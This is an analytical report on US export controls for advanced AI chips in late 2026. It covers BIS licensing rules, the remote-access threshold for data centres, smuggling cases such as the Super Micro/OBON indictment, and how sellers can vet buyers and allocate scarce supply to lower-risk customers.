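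Smugglers who buy through American companies, as Hao Global did, could try to use this exception. The monthly reports should help BIS notice an unknown company receiving hundreds of servers in Kuala Lumpur, but by then the servers will have shipped.

The United Arab Emirates gets easier terms. In July 2026 BIS cleared the Emirati government and certain companies to receive advanced chips in the country without a licence. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) cites the country's military partnership with the United States, its commitment to preventing diversion, and a promise of matching investment in American AI infrastructure. The partnership and the investment are weak evidence of where chips will end up, so the easier terms don't show that BIS considers a data centre in Abu Dhabi safer than one in Singapore.

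### The buyer's parent company

Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply controlled chips to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country, wherever the chips are going. The same applies if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries, so a sale to the German subsidiary of a Shanghai company needs a licence.

This became less clear in May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the Biden administration's worldwide licence rule. If sales to most of the world no longer needed a licence, sales to a Chinese company's unit in Malaysia might not need one either. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that they still did (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

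A BIS spokesperson told reporters that the guidance only clarified requirements in place since 2023, according to Quartz (2026), but the Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) describes an opening that the Commerce Department had created. BIS has the stronger legal argument. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), a legal summary from the time, already stated that licences were still necessary for companies anywhere with a Chinese parent. Even so, some sellers may have believed, or found it convenient to believe, that the requirement had lapsed.

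The guidance made a Singapore address much less useful as proof that a sale was allowed. The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list* describes the question as having changed from where the chips were shipped to who owned the buyer.

### The users of the data centre

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them abroad. In May 2025 BIS treated renting out chips to train AI models for Chinese companies as a red flag for military uses, but did not announce a general licence requirement. MeriTalk reports that Senator Maria Cantwell criticised the Commerce Department for allowing this to continue, citing reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips overseas. BIS says the November rule is designed to stop companies using remote computing to get round the limits on shipments.

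The rule requires a licence to send controlled chips or servers to any data centre outside the United States if the seller knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to restricted companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. BIS reviews the applications case by case, so it can still approve large rentals.

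To find how many chips this allows, divide the threshold by the TPP of one chip. For the H100:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore rent 757 H100s to restricted companies without crossing the threshold, and the 758th takes it over. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) works out the equivalents for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
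| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The B300 has a higher figure than the B200 because it does 4-bit arithmetic faster, though the two chips are about equally fast on 8-bit numbers. The threshold therefore allows fewer B300s, even for customers who gain nothing from the extra 4-bit speed.

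758 H100s is a small number for an AI data centre. They fit in 95 servers, which would cost about $27 million at the price in Earthmade's order and draw roughly a megawatt. In 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts.

Only computing power for restricted companies counts towards the threshold, so a data centre with 50,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Chinese companies and stay below it. Lawyers describe the calculation differently when there are several such tenants. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a total for all restricted companies, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes computing power supplied to "a" restricted company. A cautious seller would add up the computing power supplied to all restricted tenants.

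BIS counts data centres that share work over a network as one, so operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a tenant's chips among linked buildings. Zakaria estimated for ChinaTalk that Chinese users had remote access to about a million H100-equivalents. Supplying that many without crossing the threshold would take more than 1,300 unlinked data centres.

The limit also applies to indirect customers, so if a Korean company rents 800 H100s to train a model for a company in Beijing, those chips count toward it. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, provided the seller reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption does not cover any system that generates text, images, video or software.

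The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have not been exported. It would not stop a Chinese company that loses its rented computing power in Malaysia from renting the same amount in Texas.

### An older rule with a 50% test

Smaller data centres can need a licence under a 2023 control on chips shipped "for an entity" based in China or another embargoed country. BIS now says the control has always covered any data centre where such a company is the only remote user or uses more than half of the computing power. There is no minimum size, so a site with 100 H100s, 60 of them rented to a Chinese company, needs a licence on this reading even though it is far below 12 million TPP.

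Nvidia already requires its cloud partners to limit their Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. That limit could keep a partner just below BIS's 50% test, but a large data centre could still exceed the 12 million TPP threshold. For example, 49% of 700 B200s is 343 chips, and 334 are enough to exceed it.

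### What the seller must find out

Sellers usually can't see who rents computing power in someone else's data centre, so BIS requires them to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers and to be able to give BIS that information. The checks have to cover whether anyone based in an embargoed country owns or controls any of the customers, directly or indirectly.

If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This makes it much riskier for a seller not to ask. When a server maker sells to the data centre, the server maker has to ask for this information.

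If a data centre starts renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies after delivery, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs its permission, even if the chips never move. Sellers who ship without a licence must warn buyers of this.

### Three invented buyers

Suppose an American cloud company orders 2,000 B200s for a data centre in Malaysia, for delivery on 10 December 2026. A shipment to Malaysia would normally need a licence, but this one does not because the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The seller reports the sale to BIS by 4 January, the first business day of the next month.

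The seller still needs to know who will rent the chips, because the data-centre control has no exception for American operators. If Chinese companies will rent 300 of the B200s, their share is 10.8 million TPP and the sale needs no licence. If they also rent 50 B200s at the company's linked data centre in Tokyo, the total is 12.6 million TPP and the seller needs a licence.

Suppose a Singaporean neocloud orders 500 B200s and plans to rent 300 of them to a Chinese AI company. The seller needs a licence simply because the chips are going to Singapore. The 300 rented chips total 10.8 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but they make up 60% of the data centre's computing power, so the sale also needs a licence under BIS's reading of the 2023 control.

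Building a larger data centre wouldn't necessarily help. If it had 1,000 B200s and the tenant rented 350, the Chinese share would fall to 35%, but the tenant's computing power would rise to 12.6 million TPP. BIS presumes it will refuse a direct sale of these chips to the tenant, and it would probably be wary of a data centre that mainly serves the same company. The neocloud's best chance may be to drop the tenant and apply for an ordinary Singapore licence.

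The third buyer is a Japanese company that orders 400 B200s for a site near Osaka, a destination that doesn't require a licence. A holding company in the British Virgin Islands owns 35% of the company and won't say who its own investors are. A stake of that size wouldn't usually make its owner the ultimate parent, but the holding company might control the buyer in another way, such as by appointing its directors. If the ultimate parent turns out to be in China, the sale needs a licence that BIS would presumably refuse.

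The order is also large enough to trigger the data-centre control. Four hundred B200s have 14.4 million TPP, so the site could cross the threshold if Chinese customers rented most of it. If the buyer won't disclose its customer checks either, the seller can't safely ship. The buyer's Japanese address offers little reassurance, since the defendants in the Taiwanese server case allegedly used a company in Japan as a transit point. The seller can keep asking, apply for a licence, or sell the chips to a buyer whose owners it can identify.

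### Existing contracts

Data centres that already supplied a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. The rule doesn't define "significant volume", though A&O Shearman suggests it is reasonable to expect the term to include anything above 12 million TPP. Shipments already on their way on 19 November can proceed under the earlier terms if they arrive within 30 days.

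The rule is less clear about recommendation systems. Katten points out that, according to the rule's introduction, operators serving these systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence, which seems to contradict the exemption in the rule itself.

### Objections to BIS's legal position

BIS previously advised that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no hardware, software or technology. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over such services, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule. BIS has said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

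BIS's position is reasonable for new shipments. It has long been able to require a licence for a product because of how the buyer will use it, and a chip bound for a data centre with a large Chinese tenant fits that pattern. Its position is weaker for chips that a data centre already owns. WilmerHale says the rule doesn't specify which prohibition the 90-day licences would exempt existing operators from.

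The 50% test has drawn sharper criticism because BIS says the test has applied since 2023. Companies that relied on the earlier advice could now be in breach for rentals they thought were legal, and BIS says those that violated the control should report themselves. *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, in The National Law Review, calls this reading retroactive and notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting out computing power. The criticism seems fair because BIS treated the same rentals as only a red flag in 2025, which is hard to explain if it had always read the control this way.

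Some data-centre operators may be unable to supply the information BIS wants. Colocation companies provide the building, power and cooling, while tenants bring their own servers, so the companies may not know who ultimately uses the chips. An analyst at MBSB Research said in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that most Malaysian operators also have confidentiality agreements with their clients.

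### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia has a lot of business at stake. People in its data-centre industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Much of that may be ordinary cloud computing, which the rule doesn't cover, but the threshold is equivalent to only about a megawatt of H100s.

The effect on the wider economy looks modest. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the restrictions could lower economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027 in the worst case, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That case assumed six months of disruption to data centres and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction.

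Malaysia's government has promised to comply and is asking Washington what the rule requires. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, wants clarification on services to third parties and says the government will inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once it has official details.

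Singapore has offered to help American officials check how companies there use advanced chips. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the government tracks chips in local data centres and that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's chip revenue but only 1% of the chips in use, according to 2025 figures in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Wong also said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but does act against businesses that use the country to evade them.

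Malaysia has much less information. On 1 December Johari told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and asked the United States for a list. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose how many controlled GPUs they import, but it doesn't expect to introduce its data-centre bill until 2027. Because BIS considers each country's export controls when it reviews a licence application, the missing records could count against Malaysian buyers who have done nothing wrong.

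## Checking a buyer before the sale

To tell whether a sale needs a licence, a seller has to know who owns the buyer and who will use the chips. Most of that information comes from the buyer, who may be lying, so checks are most useful when someone independent of the buyer can confirm the answers.

US law holds sellers responsible for what they know, which includes being aware that a violation is highly probable. The law firm Hughes Hubbard expects suppliers to ask data-centre operators about anything that US authorities might later call a high probability of a violation, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way, Law Firms Say*. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) also forbids sellers to "self-blind" to avoid licence requirements.

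### Identity and ownership

The seller starts with the buyer's business licence, its entry in the company register, and the names of its directors and owners. BIS suggests checking whether the company was incorporated after October 2022, when the controls began. That test would have flagged ALX Solutions, the company in the earlier Californian case. Morrison Foerster points out that ALX was formed 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips the company allegedly exported.

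Hao Global, the Texas company that pleaded guilty to smuggling, would have passed the same test. Hsu founded it in 2014, but it did nothing until October 2024, when he began buying chips from a vacant office suite with a fake address, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. A seller that looked only at the register would have seen a ten-year-old American company. Asking for past accounts or the names of a few earlier customers would probably have exposed it.

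Registers are weaker evidence of ownership. They usually list the legal shareholders, and the seller has to trust that those shareholders are acting for themselves and not for someone in China.

### Screening against lists

Next the seller compares the names and addresses in the deal with the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines the Entity List with other lists of restricted parties. Software does this in seconds, but it can only find companies that the government has already listed.

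Blacklisting a company can take years. Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023, and the US government did not blacklist it until November 2026, according to Thomas in *Jensen Huang Said Nvidia's Blackwell Racks Were Too Big to Smuggle*. Screening the company's name before then would have turned up nothing, and in that time it reportedly imported 136,000 GPUs. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

BIS also asks sellers to check addresses, and treats it as a red flag if a buyer's address is the same as a listed party's or similar to it. This helps when a listed company opens a new business next door, but it will also flag some innocent tenants of large office buildings.

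### The end-user certificate

An end-user certificate is a signed statement of who will operate the chips and for what purpose. BIS suggests that sellers also ask where the chips will be installed, where the buyer and end user are headquartered, and whether the buyer plans to use the chips, stock them or resell them. The buyer should promise to follow the US rules and to require its own customers to do the same.

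The certificate is useful largely because it gives the seller specific claims to check. The seller can look up the delivery address, or find the end user's telephone number independently and call. The signature alone provides very little assurance. Hsu, for example, acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the United States without a licence, and then exported them.

An honest certificate may also cover only the first of several sales. In November 2026 Bloomberg traced a rack of 72 Blackwell chips to a Shanghai data centre, and the rack's serial number led to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, which declined to say who had bought it. The first buyer may have told the truth, since such equipment often changes hands several times before anyone installs it, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* notes.

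### BIS's red flags

The May 2025 guidance sets out eleven red flags for AI chips. Several concern buyers that show little sign of being a real business, such as one with almost no online presence, a virtual office, or a home address and an order far too big for personal use. Others concern buyers that won't name their parent company or say where the chips will be installed, and deliveries to businesses with no obvious need for AI chips, such as freight forwarders. The guidance also flags data centres that can't confirm they have the power, cooling and space for the servers, and cloud companies that can't confirm their users are not headquartered in China.

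Some of these signs are more informative than others. One red flag is that the customer received no advanced chips before October 2022. That is true of most neoclouds, because the boom in AI computing began at about the same time as the controls, so it hardly helps distinguish honest buyers from smugglers. A refusal to say where the machines will go is much more informative, because a company about to spend $50 million on servers has usually thought about where to put them.

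A red flag doesn't prohibit a sale. The seller has to resolve it first, and BIS does not specify how much evidence is enough.

### Where the money comes from

Hao Global had "virtually no assets or resources", the US attorney in Houston said, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Hsu paid for the chips with money from companies and individuals tied to China, including a Hong Kong logistics company. His supplier, a North Carolina company, received about $53 million.

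The supplier may not have known where this money came from. If a Hong Kong company pays Hao Global and Hao Global pays the supplier, the supplier's records show only a payment from an American customer. Hao Global's bank would see the earlier transfer but might know nothing about the chips. Morrison Foerster advises banks to look for payments from companies that don't appear in the shipping documents, and for new companies that start moving large sums soon after a rule changes.

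A seller can ask how the buyer is financing the order, then call the lender or investor. A dormant company would struggle to explain where $53 million came from. But a convincing answer doesn't show who will use the chips, because a genuine loan can still be repaid with money from a Chinese customer.

### Somewhere to install the machines

BIS recommends getting a written statement from the data centre that the end user has permission to operate there and that the site can run the servers. It also recommends a site visit or an independent auditor. Verifying the data centre is probably the most useful check on a large order because a data centre is hard to fake, and the landlord and the electricity company have records of it.

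A site visit can still miss a false claim. In the Taiwanese case, Nvidia and Super Micro staff toured a real data centre, but prosecutors say the lie was about Flying Tiger's lease. A call from the compliance department to the landlord would have been a better check on the lease than a tour.

Confirming that a site and its lease are real also doesn't show who will use the chips. Datasection, a Japanese company that had recently moved from marketing services into AI data centres, agreed in 2025 to pay $272 million for 5,000 B200s near Osaka. The site's only user is reportedly Tencent, the Chinese internet company (ServerNews, *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*). Datasection won't confirm the customer's name but says that Nvidia and the Commerce Department approved its use of the chips. Renting them out this way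 was legal at the time and wasn't diversion. Under the November 2026 rule, 5,000 B200s rented to a Chinese company would come to 180 million TPP, fifteen times the licence threshold.

### The Super Micro case

Super Micro's sales to a company in Southeast Asia tested nearly all of these checks. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people over the sales: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member who also ran business development; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due in March 2027. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

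The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that false records named it as the end user. Between late April and mid-May 2025, servers worth at least $510 million, about a fifth of the total, allegedly went on to China.

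Bloomberg's sources identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok company, and said Alibaba was among the final customers. Alibaba told Reuters it has no business ties with OBON or Super Micro and has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. US authorities have not publicly named OBON or charged it.

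If the identification is right, the buyer would have passed the simpler checks. OBON had been registered in Thailand as a computer wholesaler since June 2018, four years before the controls. Thailand was a friendly country, and shipments there needed no licence. OBON had also helped to create Siam AI, Nvidia's first Thai cloud partner. The American Bazaar reports that Siam AI's chief executive, who used to work at OBON, says his company had no part in the alleged smuggling.

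Thairath Online found other facts that should have worried a seller: OBON had a single director and registered capital of 100 million baht, or roughly $3 million. The alleged purchases were worth about 800 times that. A company can borrow to spend more than its registered capital, but a gap this large is a good reason to ask who is paying.

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang then worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, helped control what auditors could see, and helped produce false leases showing that Company-1 had enough data-centre space. Allegedly, when Super Micro audited the customer in August 2025,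 the auditors saw non-working copies of servers that were already in China, and government inspectors later encountered the same deception.

The warning worked, but people with an interest in the sale supplied the evidence meant to resolve it. The auditors also visited a warehouse. Even if every server there had been genuine, the visit would not have explained why the servers were in storage, since a company that buys $2.5 billion of AI servers to run a cloud service should want them running.

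An earlier review had missed the problem too. Super Micro's auditor, EY, resigned in 2024, and a special committee of the board then examined eleven export transactions that EY had noted. According to Deep Quarry, a newsletter that reproduced parts of the findings, Super Micro concluded at the time that it had broken no export controls and that its compliance programme was reasonably designed. The alleged scheme was already under way (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). The committee asked whether each transaction complied with the law when it shipped. A shipment to a Thai company could easily pass that test on paper, and the problem was much easier to see in the customer's total orders than in any single order.

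*A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (2026) describes Super Micro as a victim and says the schemes deceived its compliance team. In August 2026, a second board investigation reported that it had found no evidence that current senior managers knew about the schemes. The company took action against staff in sales, technical support and business development, and dismissed some. The compliance team may have been deceived, but it had been suspicious enough to stop shipments. A co-founder responsible for winning business should not have been able to influence whether they restarted.

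### How much power the servers needed

US officials say Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts or so of data-centre space that its servers required, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. This can be checked with a short calculation:

power needed = (number of chips ÷ 8) × power per server

The number of chips in the Super Micro case isn't public. The twelve cases on Epoch AI's list involve about 157,000 chips. Subtracting 50,000 for Megaspeed and perhaps 30,000 for the ten smaller cases leaves a little under 80,000 for Super Micro. The list also puts the Super Micro case at 141,000 H100-equivalents, which suggests that about half the chips were B200s and the rest H100s or H200s. The indictment mentions all three models.

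Nvidia rates its eight-chip B200 server at about 14.3 kilowatts and its H100 server at 10.2, so applying 14 kilowatts to every server would overstate the power needed. The table also includes two estimates based on price. One uses Earthmade's order, at about $281,000 for an H100 server, and the other uses Datasection's purchase, at about $435,000 for eight B200s, which may include other equipment.

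| Assumption | Servers | Chips | Power for the servers alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80,000 chips, all B200s | 10,000 | 80,000 | 143 MW |
| 80,000 chips, half of them B200s | 10,000 | 80,000 | 123 MW |
| 80,000 chips, all H100s or H200s | 10,000 | 80,000 | 102 MW |
| $2.5 billion at Earthmade's price | 8,900 | 71,000 | 91 MW |
| $2.5 billion at Datasection's price | 5,700 | 46,000 | 82 MW |

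Cooling and electrical losses might add another 30%, which takes even the lowest estimate above 100 megawatts. Servers don't always run at their rated power, but a data centre needs enough wiring and cooling for close to that much. The estimates support the officials' figure, which doesn't depend much on the exact chip mix.

OBON had no publicly known data centre on this scale. In May 2024 it announced that it would install Nvidia servers in a small data centre in Bangkok, according to The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026). Engadget reports that all the AI data centres running in Thailand total only a few hundred megawatts. Telecompaper's *DataSection to deploy 4,696 Nvidia B200 GPUs at Thailand AI data centre* describes a site that Datasection has announced near Bangkok, with 587 servers and 4,696 B200s. Those servers need about 8.4 megawatts.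 OBON's purchases would have filled ten to seventeen such sites.

Super Micro could have done this calculation before the total reached $2.5 billion. The $510 million of servers from the spring of 2025 alone would have needed 17 or 18 megawatts. BIS's guidance, which asks for extra scrutiny of data centres above ten megawatts, came out on 13 May 2025, when many of those servers had presumably left. But a seller doesn't need official guidance to ask a customer where it plans to install more than a thousand new servers.

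The calculation can be wrong if a buyer has sites the seller doesn't know about, so the seller should ask for a full list. It can also miss a buyer that spreads its orders among several server makers, since each of them sees only part of the total. Nvidia can better add up the orders, provided the server makers tell it who their customers are.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia rejects the officials' criticism. "A startup's growth plan in a friendly nation is an opportunity for America," a spokesperson said, not a red flag. The company added that a startup can borrow against its servers, which helps it secure data-centre space.

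Companies often order chips before they have finished a building, so a rule that they must have the space first would favour established cloud companies. Datasection would have looked unpromising on its record alone, but it signed its customer in July 2025, and by August its servers were arriving at a real site in Osaka.

The argument is much weaker for OBON. A growth plan explains why a company would order more servers than it can run today, but not why it would take delivery before it could run them. AI chips lose value as newer models appear, so a start-up with $2.5 billion of servers in storage would lose money every month. Lenders would also want to know when the servers would start bringing in revenue. Nvidia's explanation would make sense if OBON had been leasing space about as fast as it was buying servers, but US officials say it wasn't.

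BIS's guidance also contradicts Nvidia fairly directly, because it lists as a red flag a data centre's inability to confirm that it has the necessary infrastructure. Nvidia could fairly answer that this guidance did not exist in 2024 and that Super Micro made the sales, but neither point explains why a large mismatch did not warrant a question.

A supplier could accept the growth plan and still control the risk by delivering in stages. It might ship 500 servers once the buyer has seven megawatts ready, and the next 500 once those are running and the buyer has power for more. A smuggler would then have to build a working data centre to keep receiving chips, while an honest start-up would lose little, since it couldn't have used the later servers any sooner.

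### The $170 million Thai order

One company's compliance controls stopped an order from a group charged in March 2026 with conspiring to send servers to China through Thailand. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes the case against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English. In October 2023 English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, and 600 of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for China. Prosecutors say the group faked end-user certificates and used phoney buyers in Thailand. A second order, for 500 servers, also failed.

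Some documents prove little about a buyer because they can be faked. When Kelly messaged English about another company's convincing website, pitch decks and financial records, English allegedly replied that he had faked such things weeks earlier.

English and his partners were outsiders who allegedly used forged papers to smuggle chips. One telephone call to the end user named on a certificate exposes the forgery if that company has never heard of the order. Calling Company-1 would have achieved nothing, because its executives, who prosecutors say were part of the scheme, would have confirmed every order. The alleged conspirators in the Super Micro case also had a senior colleague at the seller, which English and his partners apparently did not. Calling the buyer therefore works well against forgery but hardly at all against a real company that is lying. To catch that company, the seller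 needs evidence from a landlord, an electricity company or a lender.

### Grading buyers by risk

A seller can't investigate every buyer as thoroughly as OBON deserved, so it needs some way to decide where to look harder. One obvious method is to give points for each check and add them up. That would have worked badly here, because OBON's age, nationality and connection with a national AI project would have offset its missing data centre. It is safer to let the worst unresolved answer set the grade:

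| Grade | What the seller has confirmed with someone other than the buyer | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low risk | Owners, source of funds, main users, and enough power and space for everything ordered so far | Ships |
| Medium risk | The same, except that part of the site is unfinished | Ships what the site can run now and the rest in stages |
| High risk | One or more of these remains unknown, or two answers conflict | Holds the order until staff with no stake in the sale resolve the problem |

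The licence rules still apply to all three grades. Within each grade, the seller should do more checking on larger orders. A 2% chance of diversion on an order for 10,000 servers means an expected loss of 200 servers, while a 30% chance on an order for ten servers means an expected loss of three.

Any such scheme will make many mistakes, mainly because most buyers are honest. Nobody knows what share of orders from young data-centre companies end in diversion, but if it were 5%, 50 out of 1,000 orders would be headed for China. If 80% of the smugglers and 10% of the honest buyers appeared to have too little space for their servers, the seller would flag 40 smugglers and 95 honest companies, and miss ten smugglers.

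If the seller refused every buyer it flagged, about 70% of the companies it turned away would be honest. Suppose instead that it holds these orders and checks with landlords and electricity companies, and that this clears 85 of the honest buyers but also wrongly clears about eight smugglers. The seller would then refuse 32 smugglers and ten honest buyers, and supply 18 smugglers in total. These figures are invented, but the follow-up check would improve the results under most plausible assumptions, so a red flag is much more useful as a reason to investigate an order than as a reason to refuse it.

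Smugglers who pass these checks will tend to be the better-organised ones. A company like Megaspeed, with tens of thousands of chips running at its own sites, can look safe on every line of the table unless someone compares how many chips it has bought with how many it has installed. Buyers can also learn which checks a seller relies on, and smugglers have a reason to forge leases once sellers ask for them.

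Wrongful refusals mostly affect new companies and buyers whose landlords or customers insist on confidentiality, and they become more common after a scandal. Nvidia reportedly tightened its checks on AI servers after the Super Micro investigations (Chen, 2026, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*). Thailand Business News reports that in late November 2026 Nvidia told server makers, including Dell and Super Micro, to suspend deliveries of advanced AI servers to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries (*Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries*, 2026). The new licence requirements may explain much of this, but a halt across whole countries stops deliveries to companies with finished data centres as well as to those with rented warehouses.

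Sellers also get lopsided feedback on their mistakes. A seller that supplies a smuggler may find out years later from an indictment, but it will probably never know if it has refused an honest company. It could learn something by checking, a year or two later, whether the buyers it turned away had opened data centres with chips from someone else.

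## Whether a supplier can put lower-risk buyers first

A seller that has graded its buyers by risk can fill the safest orders first and make the riskiest buyers wait. When orders exceed supply, this should cost the seller almost nothing, provided that a safer buyer wants the same chip from the same seller at about the same price and time. In late 2026 that seems to be true of Nvidia's newest chips. It is much less true of older chips and chips designed for China, and it may not be true for every server maker.

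### A worked example

In an invented example, a supplier has 100 chips. Low-risk buyers have ordered 120 and high-risk buyers 30, all at the same price. Each chip sold to a high-risk buyer has a 30% chance of diversion, and low-risk buyers never divert theirs.

A supplier can share out chips pro rata, giving every buyer the same fraction of its order. With 100 chips and orders for 150, each buyer gets two-thirds of its order. The low-risk buyers receive 80 chips and the high-risk buyers 20, so the supplier should expect 20 × 0.3 = 6 chips to be diverted. If it serves the low-risk buyers first, they take all 100 chips, and it should expect none to be diverted while earning the same revenue.

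Pro rata supply also rewards buyers who inflate their orders. If the high-risk buyers double their orders to 60, they receive 33 chips and the expected loss rises to 10.

The table changes one assumption at a time. It counts revenue in chips sold at the normal price.

| Assumption | How the supplier shares out the chips | Revenue | Expected diversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original numbers | Pro rata | 100 | 6 |
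| | Low-risk buyers first | 100 | 0 |
| Low-risk buyers order only 90 | Pro rata | 100 | 7.5 |
| | Low-risk buyers first, the rest to high-risk buyers | 100 | 3 |
| | Low-risk buyers only | 90 | 0 |
| High-risk buyers pay 10% more | Pro rata | 102 | 6 |
| | Low-risk buyers first | 100 | 0 |
| Some grades are wrong | Pro rata | 100 | 6 |
| | Buyers graded low-risk first | 100 | 2.7 |

When low-risk orders fall to 90, the supplier has ten chips that no safe buyer wants. It can sell them to high-risk buyers and expect to lose three, or keep them and give up a tenth of its revenue. A simple formula compares this with the other cases:

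cost of preventing one diversion = revenue given up per chip ÷ chance that the chip would have been diverted

If a chip stays unsold, preventing a diversion costs the supplier 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.3 times the price of a chip. At $35,000 a chip, that is about $117,000. If a safer buyer is waiting and the supplier gives up only a 10% premium, the cost is 0.1 ÷ 0.3 of the price, or about $12,000. A supplier could also offer leftover chips to safer buyers at a discount. At 20% off, preventing a diversion costs about $23,000, so the supplier should try a lower price before deciding that nobody else wants the chips.

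The result also depends on the buyer's actual diversion risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 30%, giving up a 10% premium costs the supplier five chips' worth of revenue for each diversion prevented.

Smugglers can probably pay much more than 10% extra. The Next Web reports that B300 servers have sold in China for around $1 million, close to double the American list price. Nvidia says it charges uniform prices, so it should receive little of that premium. A small reseller can charge whatever a buyer will pay, and if it turns down a 50% premium, it gives up five times the amount shown in the table.

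The last case in the table assumes that ten of the 30 high-risk orders look safe and 20 of the 120 low-risk orders look risky. The supplier then has 110 orders graded low-risk for its 100 chips. About nine chips go to high-risk buyers, and the supplier expects to lose 2.7 chips. That is still less than half the loss under pro rata supply, but the honest buyers behind the 20 misgraded orders get nothing.

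Grades assigned at random would do no better than pro rata. Grading could do worse than pro rata if smugglers were better than honest start-ups at looking safe. Suppose all 30 high-risk orders passed as safe while 30 honest ones failed. A quarter of the chips would then go to high-risk buyers, and the expected loss would be 7.5. High-risk buyers could plausibly pass as safe, since Flying Tiger allegedly got onto Nvidia's approved list while planning to send its servers to China.

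### How short supply is in late 2026

In August 2026 Nvidia said its customers' forecasts implied that its growth would double in its next financial year, which runs to January 2028. It expected to grow by only about 70% because it couldn't get enough parts. Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) also forecasts that supply will remain a bottleneck at least until the end of that year. Fortune (2026) quotes Huang as saying of the supply chain that "everybody is really running flat out". In November Nvidia raised its growth forecast to 75%.

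An analyst on the August call took the customers' forecasts to mean growth of 100%. If this year's sales are set at 100, customers would want 200 next year, and Nvidia can deliver 175, or seven-eighths of that. Customers would then order about 114 chips for every 100 available, compared with 150 in the worked example. On these rough figures, Nvidia could turn away every high-risk buyer without losing a sale only if those buyers accounted for less than about an eighth of orders.

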